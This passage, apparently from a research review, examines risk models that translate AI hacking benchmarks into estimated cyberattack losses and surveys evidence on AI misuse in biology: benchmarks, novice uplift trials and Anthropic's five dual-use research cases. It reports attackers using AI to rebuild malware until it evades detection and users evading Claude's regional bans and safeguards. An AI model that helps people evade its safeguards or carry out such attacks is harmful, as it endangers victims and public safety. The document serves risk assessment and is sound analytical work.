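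Raising the chance of success at one step can also lower the chance of success at the next. Suppose attackers try 100 networks, get into the 25 weakest and complete the attack on 20 of them. AI then gets them into 25 better-defended networks as well, but they complete the attack on only five of those. Break-ins have doubled to 50, while completed attacks have risen from 20 to 25. A researcher who doubled the first probability and left the rest unchanged would have predicted 40 completed attacks. Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded, which helps only if the experts consider how the mix of victims might change.

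### A ransomware scenario without AI

The nine scenarios range from amateurs redirecting company invoices by email to a leading state's spies stealing weapons designs. Murray and colleagues chose common or realistic kinds of attack in which they expected AI to make a difference, so their results can't show what share of all cyberattacks AI makes worse.

In the one scenario explained in full, criminal groups of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies through flaws in public-facing software, then steal and encrypt data and demand a ransom. In the baseline, AI gives these groups no significant help.

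To estimate the number of groups, the researchers started with about 700 ransomware affiliates, criminals who use ransomware supplied by someone else. They assumed that about 200 were groups of the right size and that 40% of those attacked companies of this size. They assumed that 40% of the remaining 80 both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40. They estimated that each group makes 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500.

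The attack has nine steps, and their success rates, which range from 50% to 90%, multiply to a 6.4% chance that the whole attack succeeds. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery rather than the ransom. The expected loss is then 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

As a check, Murray and colleagues calculated that each group would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If all the roughly 3,000 people they believed to be affiliates earned at the same rate, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, had estimated $813 million for 2024. The comparison suggests the baseline has the right order of magnitude, but it doesn't test the number of attempts and the success rate separately. Two of the three calculations behind the figure of 200 attempts assumed a success rate of about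 10%. If the true rate is lower, the groups must be making more attempts to earn the same money.

### From benchmark tasks to probabilities

Murray and colleagues considered more than 20 hacking benchmarks and chose Cybench, which uses competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. They matched each factor in the formula to one of the two. BountyBench is a reasonable fit for breaking into public-facing software. They used Cybench for moving through a network, though they acknowledged that neither benchmark fits well. They also used Cybench for ransom negotiations, because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well criminals could encrypt a victim's data.

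They found no suitable benchmark for social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving up access or money, so even their phishing estimates depend on hacking tasks. They list this as a limitation, and it is a serious one because phishing by amateurs showed the largest effect from the AI available in late 2025.

The researchers also had to turn each benchmark score into a statement that experts could judge. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to imagine an AI that could solve a given task and every easier one. Real systems don't follow this order so neatly. The best agent on BountyBench had solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Those ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. This method gives the agent some credit for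 the hard tasks it solved, but it meant the experts were judging an agent with different abilities from the real one.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes the general method. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tested it on a single factor, the chance that someone succeeds in developing malware. For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues recruited nine cybersecurity experts to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and revised their estimates.

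Experts at the workshop disagreed on questions that no benchmark could settle. Some thought AI would bring in few new ransomware groups, because the main barriers are reputation and money. The LockBit gang, for instance, had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new affiliates. Others thought newcomers could use old, publicly available ransomware code instead of relying on an established gang.

Nine scenarios would have required thousands of such estimates, so the researchers used human experts only for this scenario. For the rest, they prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists.

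A Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' estimates. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible losses. Drawing every value from the same expert keeps a pessimist's high estimates together. Mixing experts would often offset one person's high values with another's low ones, making the spread look too narrow.

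### What the models estimate

The table gives the most likely values for the ransomware scenario. The AI column comes from the simulated experts and assumes a system that can solve both benchmarks.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 18 | BountyBench |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 250 | BountyBench |
| Getting in | 60% | 77% | BountyBench |
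| Running malicious code | 50% | 60% | BountyBench |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 82% | BountyBench |
| Moving through the network | 65% | 71% | Cybench |
| Encrypting data | 80% | 84% | Cybench |

No step improves by more than 28%, but together the five improvements roughly double the chance of success, and the number of attacks more than doubles. But multiplying the most likely values overstates the total, because several of the estimates have long tails on the low side. For example, the simulated experts' range for getting in runs from 25% to 92%.

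The full simulation gives a most likely yearly loss of $103 million with the best AI of late 2025 (90% range $8.8 million to $1.75 billion) and $196 million with AI that solves both benchmarks (90% range $30 million to $2.9 billion). The ranges overlap so much that the near doubling is much less certain than it appears from the two central figures.

The AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, and AI that solved both benchmarks raised the estimates further. Neither low-skilled nor high-skilled attackers consistently benefited more. No single factor explained most of the increase, and the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

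In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, the AI of late 2025 lowered expected losses. The simulated experts thought it would mislead attackers and slow them down. Murray and colleagues also give a technical cause: the simulated experts' ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which pulled the averages down. A lasting fall in losses is implausible in any case, because attackers can stop using a tool that hinders them. GTG-20006, the Russian-speaking espionage operation, had AI rebuild its malware until it escaped detection, which is close to the method in the espionage scenario. The group may have had better models than those of late 2025, but it evidently found them useful.

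The simulated experts were also more conservative than the human experts. In the ransomware scenario, their probabilities differed from the human experts' by 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of groups were up to 70% lower. Because these differences compound, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total losses was sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate.

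Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated panels more broadly. (Fritz also worked on the nine risk models.) Panels built on two leading models predicted AI agents' scores on three hacking benchmarks, and their predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.91 to 0.98. But the actual score fell within the panellists' stated ranges only 39% to 80% of the time across the benchmarks. Lorenz and Fritz also traced one gap between the human and simulated ransomware estimates to an ambiguous question, and a rerun with clearer wording gave consistent answers. Their tests show that simulated experts can predict scores from other scores and often agree with people, but not that either kind of expert can predict harm.

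### What the formula leaves out

Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker in a scenario has unrestricted access to the AI and makes full use of it, and that defenders don't respond. The estimates therefore leave out access and adoption, two of the stages between capability and damage. The researchers suggest multiplying the estimates by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but they didn't do so because attackers could still get around the safeguards of leading models.

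Anterola and colleagues include a multiplier of this kind. It is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers, lower for one that only approved users can reach, and possibly higher for an open-weight model. Two models with the same score can then have different risk estimates, as they probably should, given the contrasting records of restricted and unrestricted models. However, Anterola and colleagues chose the values for illustration and say that this part of the calculation has the weakest evidence.

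The ransomware scenario has no separate step for avoiding detection, because Murray and colleagues expect evasion to show up in the other steps and don't want to count it twice. That is sensible for a baseline, but it makes AI that helps mainly with evasion harder to represent, and evasion was one of the most common uses of AI among the hackers Anthropic banned.

Cybench has also become too easy for this purpose. The researchers wanted benchmarks that AI had not yet mastered, but within months of their report the best models had essentially reached the maximum score. The factors tied to Cybench now have the same estimated value for every leading model, including those that later took over AISI's hardest simulated network. Switching to a harder benchmark would require a new round of expert estimates.

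### Risk thresholds from Bayesian networks

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using this kind of modelling to set safety thresholds. They criticise companies for setting yes-or-no cut-offs in vague terms such as "meaningful" help. They would instead estimate the probability that a model pushes risk past a level society won't tolerate. They recognise that statistics can't determine this level and that society has to choose it.

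Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Murray and colleagues' risk models are also Bayesian networks, but simple ones designed to calculate the overall chance of success. They can't, for example, calculate the chance that an attacker succeeded at one step given success at another. The networks Jackson and colleagues propose would be richer. They would include defences and allow an analyst to work backwards from an outcome to its likely causes.

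Risk modelers also want their estimates to change as evidence arrives. One method is to treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of past cases. Suppose experts put the success rate of a step at 30%, and the model treats this as six successes in 20 cases. Investigators then record ten real attempts, five of them successful. The new estimate is 11 successes in 30 cases, or 37%. If the model had treated the experts' estimate as 200 cases, the new estimate would be only 31%.

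This method is vulnerable to gaps in the incident record. If the five failures had gone unreported, the count would have been 11 successes in 25 cases, or 44%. A network that learned from public reports could therefore become steadily less accurate.

Jackson and colleagues have so far published only an illustrative network for phishing, whose final outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. They say there is still no standard method for turning test results into the probabilities such a network needs. Murray and colleagues' expert estimates are one way to supply those probabilities, but they also lack objective data linking a benchmark score to what attackers gain.

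### Checking the estimates against incidents

None of these researchers reports checking their estimates of AI's effect against later incidents. Jackson and colleagues propose testing whether an existing risk model would have predicted the two Claude campaigns of 2025 from earlier data, but they had no finished model to test. Murray and colleagues published in December 2025, before most of the known intrusions in which AI carried out attack tasks.

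Incidents since then give some reason to think that the simulated experts' estimates of attack attempts were too low. Even with AI that solved both benchmarks, they expected a ransomware group to make about 250 attempts a year, with an upper estimate of about 700, because more attempts would increase the risk of being caught. In October 2026 Vapor Panda targeted over 200 organisations in a single campaign, and Storm-0940's agents tried to sign in to accounts at more than 2,250. The comparison can't refute the estimates, because both groups are linked to China and are not ransomware gangs, and trying to sign in takes less work than what counts as an attempt in the risk model.

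To check the estimates fairly, researchers would need to publish them before the incidents happen, along with rules for assigning each incident to a scenario. Those rules matter because people interpret the same case differently. Jackson and colleagues describe the criminal behind the 2025 extortion operation as having limited technical skills, although that person gave Claude detailed attack methods. Whether the attacker was classed as a novice or an expert would determine which of the nine scenarios the case tested.

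The researchers would also have to predict how many attacks will be publicly reported, since nobody can observe the true number. If a risk model implies 160 intrusions and one in 16 becomes public, an incident tracker should list about ten. The researchers would have to state the expected reporting rate in advance, because otherwise they could attribute any shortfall to unreported attacks. They would also need to know which AI system the attackers used, but public reports often omit this.

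Total losses would be a poor test, because almost any result would fall between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion. Comparing scenarios would be a stricter test. Murray and colleagues' estimates imply that the AI of late 2025 helped amateur phishers much more than it helped gangs attacking large companies. Researchers could check that difference without knowing the total for either group, as long as reporting of both had changed by about the same amount.

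Researchers could use the record to confirm a large effect long before they could confirm a small one. If AI doubled the number of recorded attacks of some kind from 100 to 200 a year, the increase would be almost six times the typical chance variation. An 11% increase, as in the invented example, would be smaller than that variation. Researchers would need about 700 cases in the first year to distinguish it from chance with reasonable confidence, even if reporting and defences stayed the same.

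Finally, like any forecast based on benchmarks, the estimates would have to beat one based on the recent rate of attacks alone.

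## The evidence on AI misuse in biology

Biology has no incident record comparable to the one in cybersecurity. Researchers can draw on benchmark scores, a small number of experiments with volunteers, and very few attacks of any kind. Most of the experiments include people attempting the same tasks without AI, which gives biology one advantage over cybersecurity.

### What biology benchmarks ask

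Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight AI companies' biology tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI. Three public benchmarks appeared most often in the companies' safety documents.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the nonprofit SecureBio, measures how well a model can solve problems in complicated virology experiments, often with images. The questions are meant to be impossible to answer by searching online. Many depend on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists gain from experience and seldom write down. LAB-Bench covers general biology research, and in one part the model must find an error deliberately inserted into a published procedure. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge.

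Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench. Many WMDP questions read like a science quiz. The errors in LAB-Bench's procedures are artificial, and anyone following one of those procedures in real life could look up the correct version.

Virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialties, but the scoring is strict. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, explain that each question lists between four and ten statements, and the test taker has to identify all the true ones. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time gets the whole question right 0.74⁵, or 22%, of the time. At 85% per statement, the score is 44%, so a model can score twice as high as the experts with only moderately better judgement.

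Models quickly overtook experts on public biology tests. They were mostly below expert level in early 2023, but by June 2025 they were approaching the maximum score on most tests, with VCT the main exception. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 did better on VCT than 94% of virologists in their own specialties. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year.

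By August 2026 many benchmark tasks no longer gave useful information. In the RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of statistical model as Epoch AI's combined hacking index to identify what newer AI models could do that older ones couldn't. They found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which in theory matter more for real-world risk.

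Models had not outperformed experts on every test. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, scored 43.8% on a troubleshooting test with an expert baseline of 54%. Newer tests also try to resemble laboratory work more closely. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, in which AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI was concerned that benchmarks built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

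### What a high score can show

Ho and Berg argue that a low score on these benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous. The tests leave out physical skills that people learn only by doing, and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed.

Ho and Berg don't think either omission settles the matter, because many people already have access to such laboratories and virologists don't seem to rank physical skill far above the other obstacles. They concluded in June 2025 that the tests made it plausible that AI could help amateurs develop biological weapons, but didn't provide strong evidence that it could. They largely supported Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4, since the company couldn't rule out the danger.

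If only low scores are clear evidence, the benchmarks became less useful when models started to do well. METR similarly argues that companies could use the tests to help rule out risk while experts still outperformed AI, but that they need evidence from people now that AI outperforms experts on most of the tests.

### Trials of planning and on-screen work

In the cheapest human trials, volunteers write a plan for a hypothetical attack and experts grade it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises an early example, in which RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to work with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from summer 2023. RAND found no significant difference in how workable the teams' plans were.

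Anthropic got a different result with better models. In its 2025 trials, volunteers had up to two days to write a plan, and some could use a version of Claude without safeguards. Those with Claude 4 models, particularly Opus 4, scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. But Ho and Berg found the company's description of the Opus 4 trial hard to interpret. The internet group scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times that, or 125%, without explaining whether a plan could score more than 100%.

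Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tried to make such trials easier to compare by fixing the criteria in advance. For the biological scenarios, volunteers had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the subject. One group used only public tools, another had AI from the start, and a third wrote a plan without AI and then revised it with AI. The researchers tested chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, and confirmed a material benefit from AI only in the radiological ones. Graders sometimes rated AI-assisted plans as equal to an expert's instructions. A model can therefore give expert-quality explanations without a confirmed improvement in non-experts' plans.

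Trained people may gain more from AI. In tests for Mythos Preview's release, Anthropic assessed plans by PhD-level biologists in a trial with 33 participants. Plans written with AI averaged 0.64 on Anthropic's scale, compared with 0.37 for those written with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

The newest planning trial, from November 2026, was much smaller. The AI developer Reflection gave novices five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous historical virus, using either its own model, Beam, or the open-weight Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that nine of ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of ten with Kimi K3, a difference of one person. The trial also had no group without AI, so even a larger trial of the same design could show only whether Beam was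 more helpful than a model anyone can already download, not how much either model added to ordinary research.

Studies of on-screen tasks have found the largest effects. Zhang and colleagues had 57 novices answer questions from eight biology benchmarks, including VCT, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts using the internet on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. But the researchers randomised only part of the study. The ten participants without a science background instead alternated between working with and without AI.

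In this study, AI working alone often did better than novices using AI. The tasks were benchmark questions, so a novice could do well by passing on the model's answers. Some novices apparently made the answers worse. The study is strong evidence that novices can get expert-level answers from AI, but it doesn't test whether they can act on those answers. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

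### Trials in the laboratory

Early laboratory trials were too small to be conclusive. In 2024, Anthropic tested eight people on basic procedures and saw no sign that Claude helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so the tasks may have been too easy to show a difference. Los Alamos National Laboratory later randomly assigned ten employees with no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. The AI group did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

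Active Site ran the first large trial, with 153 novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in summer 2025. They received goals but no instructions and had to choose their own materials. The AI group could use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the safety classifiers switched off.

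Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a three-quarters reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling. With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a modest effect.

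The study was large enough to reject the forecasters' median prediction of a 27% success rate, or about 21 successes in the AI group. If the true rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been far below one in 1,000.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In cell culture (growing cells in a laboratory), 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions (80% and 63%), but this was one of many comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

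Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks after seeing that few people had finished. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The most reasonable reading is that AI helped slightly with individual tasks but did not lead more people to finish, though the range is also consistent with no benefit.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

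### Missing skill or bad advice

Some people took this result as proof that the need for tacit knowledge protects against misuse by novices, while others thought the models weren't good enough yet. In November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested these explanations in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by going back to participants' notebooks and conversations with AI.

One task began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials asked for the right ones, and only 12 went on to complete the task. Most failures therefore appeared to happen at the laboratory bench. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt.

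The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41% (12 of the 29 people who chose correctly), rather than 21% (12 of all 56). The researchers acknowledge that people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. Those who chose correctly may also have been more careful or skilled, in which case 41% would be too high for the whole group.

Even so, the reanalysis weakens the case that physical skill was the main obstacle. The models often gave incorrect advice and responded poorly to badly written questions. Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. A repeat of the trial with newer models could therefore find a larger benefit even if the participants had no more physical skill.

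The finding also helps explain how models could beat virologists on VCT and still fail to help novices finish. A model with a high average score can still get one necessary step wrong. An experienced scientist might notice the error, but a novice may spend weeks acting on it.

METR's account of the trial, written by one of the trial's co-authors, gives reasons why the result could also underestimate real-world risk. Many participants were slow to learn how to use AI well, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. A determined attacker might also have more time than the trial's eight weeks. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory from the first day, which many attackers would lack.

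Laboratory trials also lag behind AI development. Developers released four new leading models while Active Site's trial was running, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after it ended. METR suggests running such trials about every six months and using them to check the benchmarks that companies run on each new model. The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between the estimated costs of creating two benchmarks, VCT ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million), so METR considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

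The trials also can't be averaged into a single estimate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing results from written tests, computer-based work and real laboratories. The fourfold improvement on benchmark questions and the lack of a clear improvement in the laboratory can both be correct, because the two kinds of test measure different things. The review recommends reporting separately how much AI helps people find information, plan, solve problems, do physical work and recover from failure.

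### What forecasters expected

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, experts' median estimate of epidemic risk rose fivefold if AI matched a top team of virologists on VCT. Most of them expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it more than five years earlier than they expected.

Experts had underestimated how soon AI would master the written test, but those who forecast the laboratory trial overestimated how much AI would help novices. According to METR, the result surprised most of the experts and skilled general forecasters, and several lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat.

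These mistakes make the experts' risk estimate harder to use. An expert who expected AI to pass the test in the 2030s may have imagined other changes by then, such as cheaper equipment or people who were better at using AI. Part of the fivefold increase might reflect those changes rather than the test score. The laboratory trial supports that suspicion for novices, since it used leading models from after the milestone and found no large benefit. But the survey covered all human-caused epidemics, including any caused by trained scientists, who were not part of the trial.

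### Attacks before AI

Very few bioterrorist attacks are on record. Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, searched the Global Terrorism Database, which the University of Maryland maintains, for attacks with biological agents. They found 33 between 1970 and 2019, or about two every three years. The attacks killed nine people and injured 806. Most of the injuries came from one campaign in Oregon in 1984, in which members of a religious commune made 751 people ill.

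The database covers attacks by individuals and groups, not by states. The count ends before chatbots came into wide use, so it provides a base rate for attacks before AI could have played much of a part, but it can't show whether AI has changed that rate. In 2026 the tracker of AI hacking incidents added about as many entries every two months as this count contains for 50 years.

### Anthropic's five cases

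On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which scientists used Claude for dual-use research, which can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. These cases, from the same report as Anthropic's hacking cases, are the closest thing biology has to a record of AI misuse. The company said it knew of no other private company that had published evidence of potential misuse of its products for biological weapons.

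| Subject of the research | What Claude did | How the safeguards responded |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Edited research documents and wrote code for the platform the scientists were using | Blocked requests for help with a grant application |
| Avian influenza in mammals | Helped to plan studies, analyse data and edit text over several weeks | Limited the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models |
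| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block the work |
| Animal venoms, with new medicines as the stated goal | Helped to build a catalogue and a system for designing molecules | Mostly did not block the work |
| Toxins and viral proteins, for a national research programme | Helped with computer-based design and progress reports | Mostly did not block the work |

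In the report, Anthropic treats the cases as evidence that scientists linked to states of concern are doing significant dual-use research and routinely get around its access controls to use Claude. Anthropic writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm," and it does not treat the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude is making worse.

Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries, partly for the scientists' safety, which is understandable but prevents outsiders from checking the account. Anthropic also chose which cases to present. In a separate review of 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

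Much of the suspicion comes from context. The chikungunya application concerned gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. In the toxin case, the researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions in progress reports vague. In all five cases, the users had got around Anthropic's ban on access from their countries.

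There is little evidence that Claude increased anyone's abilities. In the influenza case, Anthropic estimates that the help was limited and mainly clerical, because its safeguards had kept the researcher on older or smaller models. Anthropic also calls the case evidence of active laboratory programmes that develop the knowledge and materials for more dangerous viruses. That claim is harder to support, because Anthropic says the research plan was in its very early phases and inferred from labels and descriptions in the data that the group probably had virus samples.

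Claude Opus 5 more clearly saved time in the orthopoxvirus case, since it wrote the whole application, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. But a well-written application is several steps away from a laboratory result, and the research could be as useful for weakening a virus as for strengthening one.

Some coverage made the safeguards sound more effective than they were. In the subheading of *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) says the company "voluntarily blocked five concerning chats". According to Anthropic, its automated filter blocked the chikungunya application and kept the influenza researcher away from stronger models, but mostly allowed the other three projects. The company later banned accounts in the cases it had investigated. The operator of the platform in the chikungunya case returned within days, and the platform used other companies' models for requests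 that Claude would refuse.

The filter let the venom and toxin projects through by design. Anthropic built it to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these projects came from trained scientists working on new molecules with possible medical uses. Anthropic concluded that a filter can't reliably detect a user's intent in such work, and that companies should offer their models' strongest biological abilities only to users they have vetted.

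Most of the human trials also tested novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that well-equipped groups may gain relatively less from AI because they can already do so much, but that even a modest gain could matter more in their hands. The laboratory trials of novices provide almost no evidence about the kind of person in Anthropic's five cases.

### How outside experts read the cases

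Experts disagreed about how alarming the cases were. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, who oversaw biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama and read the report before its release. He called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said they gave real-world support to concerns that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to build dangerous pathogens.

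Both went further than Anthropic, whose Jacob Klein told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." He still found it concerning that a military institution was doing gain-of-function research.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious. He told Gounder that the pathogens in the report are current public health threats in parts of the world, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. Military involvement doesn't prove an offensive purpose either, since the US military also funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. Scientists who hid their identity to use Claude might have been working for a secret programme, but they might also have wanted the best tools for their careers. Another expert, who spoke anonymously, thought legitimate researchers could have been getting around a ban to use the same AI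 as their American and European colleagues.

Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better than Weber's. To judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to know the scientists' earlier publications, institution and funding, and any other signs that the country has such a programme. An AI company sees only part of this, and Anthropic published even less. Governments may have information that would support Weber's view, but the report doesn't contain it.

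Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for finding and publishing the cases but worried that its efforts were voluntary. He pointed out that no US policy requires developers to assess their models for biological risks to national security. According to Gounder, no US law required Anthropic to publish the cases either. How many cases become public will therefore depend partly on which companies choose to look for them and report them.

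## Which lessons carry over to biology

The argument for carrying the cyber record over to biology has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In cybersecurity, benchmark results gave useful warning of misuse.
2. Biology resembles cybersecurity in the respects that produced the warning.
3. So biology benchmarks deserve similar trust.

The first premise holds only in a limited sense. About three months before the espionage campaign of September 2025, tests on simulated networks showed that models had the relevant skills, but nobody used those tests to predict when such a campaign would happen. At most, then, "similar trust" means treating a high biology score as a sign that someone could soon use the ability, not as a prediction of when they will.

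Whether the second premise holds depends on why the cyber tests were informative. Three conditions seem to have mattered: the tests closely resembled the attacks, many people wanted to carry out such attacks and could get suitable models, and someone noticed the results and published them.

### Laboratory work and slow feedback

CSIS says AI threats materialised sooner in cybersecurity than elsewhere because the operations take place online and the skills are easy to check. A model can use the same tools to find a software flaw, write an exploit and run it. If it designs a biological experiment, someone still has to supply the materials and do the work.

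Two studies that CSIS describes show how far a good design can be from a physical result. In one, reported by the UK's AISI, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. As CSIS points out, the study measured protocol writing, not production. In the other, from August 2026, researchers had AI models generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether an AI-generated design has practical value until someone has made and evaluated it.

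Slow feedback also changes which benchmark score matters. If each attempt at a task has a 10% chance of success, seven attempts give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. Seven attempts take a day if each lasts an hour, but five months if each lasts three weeks, and in the slower case each failure also uses up materials and may be hard to explain. Pass@k, which allows several attempts, is therefore often the relevant score for hacking, while pass@1, which allows only one, is usually the better guide for laboratory work.

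This difference may shrink. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) says that agents may soon coordinate several specialised biological tools across planning, data analysis and repeated redesign. It also says that cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, could lower the practical barriers further. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* puts laboratory work by agents in its "High" risk tier because risk grows with autonomy. However, automation can't make cells grow much faster, and a cloud laboratory can refuse a customer.

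### Few attackers and no ransom

Lead time is shorter when more people are willing to attack. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance per month of obtaining a new capability and using it successfully. With 1,000 people, about ten succeed in the first month. With five, the average wait for the first success is about 20 months, even though the model and its benchmark score are the same.

Money helps explain why there are so many cyberattackers. Ransomware gangs can spend their earnings on better tools. A biological attack brings in no comparable income and may infect the attackers' own side. The short list of past biological attacks suggests that very few people have both wanted to carry one out and managed to.

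States are a partial exception because they don't need a profit. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, a secret Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A programme like that could use AI for years without launching an attack. But state hackers usually cause harm as soon as they succeed, because the purpose of the intrusion is to steal data.

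### What AI companies can see

Anthropic had records of Claude running commands on victims' systems in its hacking cases, but in its five biology cases it saw grant applications, data analysis and edited text, and had to infer what was happening in the laboratory. Users also hid some of the evidence. The platform in the chikungunya case used a service that retains no data, which concealed the content of requests. The account in the orthopoxvirus case belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

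Intent is also harder to recognise in biology. Downloading a stranger's password database is suspicious in itself, whereas studying how a virus evades the immune system is ordinary science. Anthropic observes that openly malicious requests often come from less sophisticated users, because careful users can present their work as beneficial. A company's count of obvious attempts may therefore leave out the most capable people.

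A large outbreak is difficult to miss, but its cause may be hard to establish. Anthropic notes that people might mistake a deliberate release of a naturally circulating virus for a natural outbreak. Investigators would have to show that there had been an attack before they could ask whether AI had contributed.

### Repair and severity

After an intrusion, an organisation can close the flaw, replace passwords and restore its data. Recovery is expensive, but other organisations can learn from the attack, which helps to limit later ones. An infectious disease, however, can keep spreading while people work out how to respond. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that public health systems often identify threats only after they have begun to spread.

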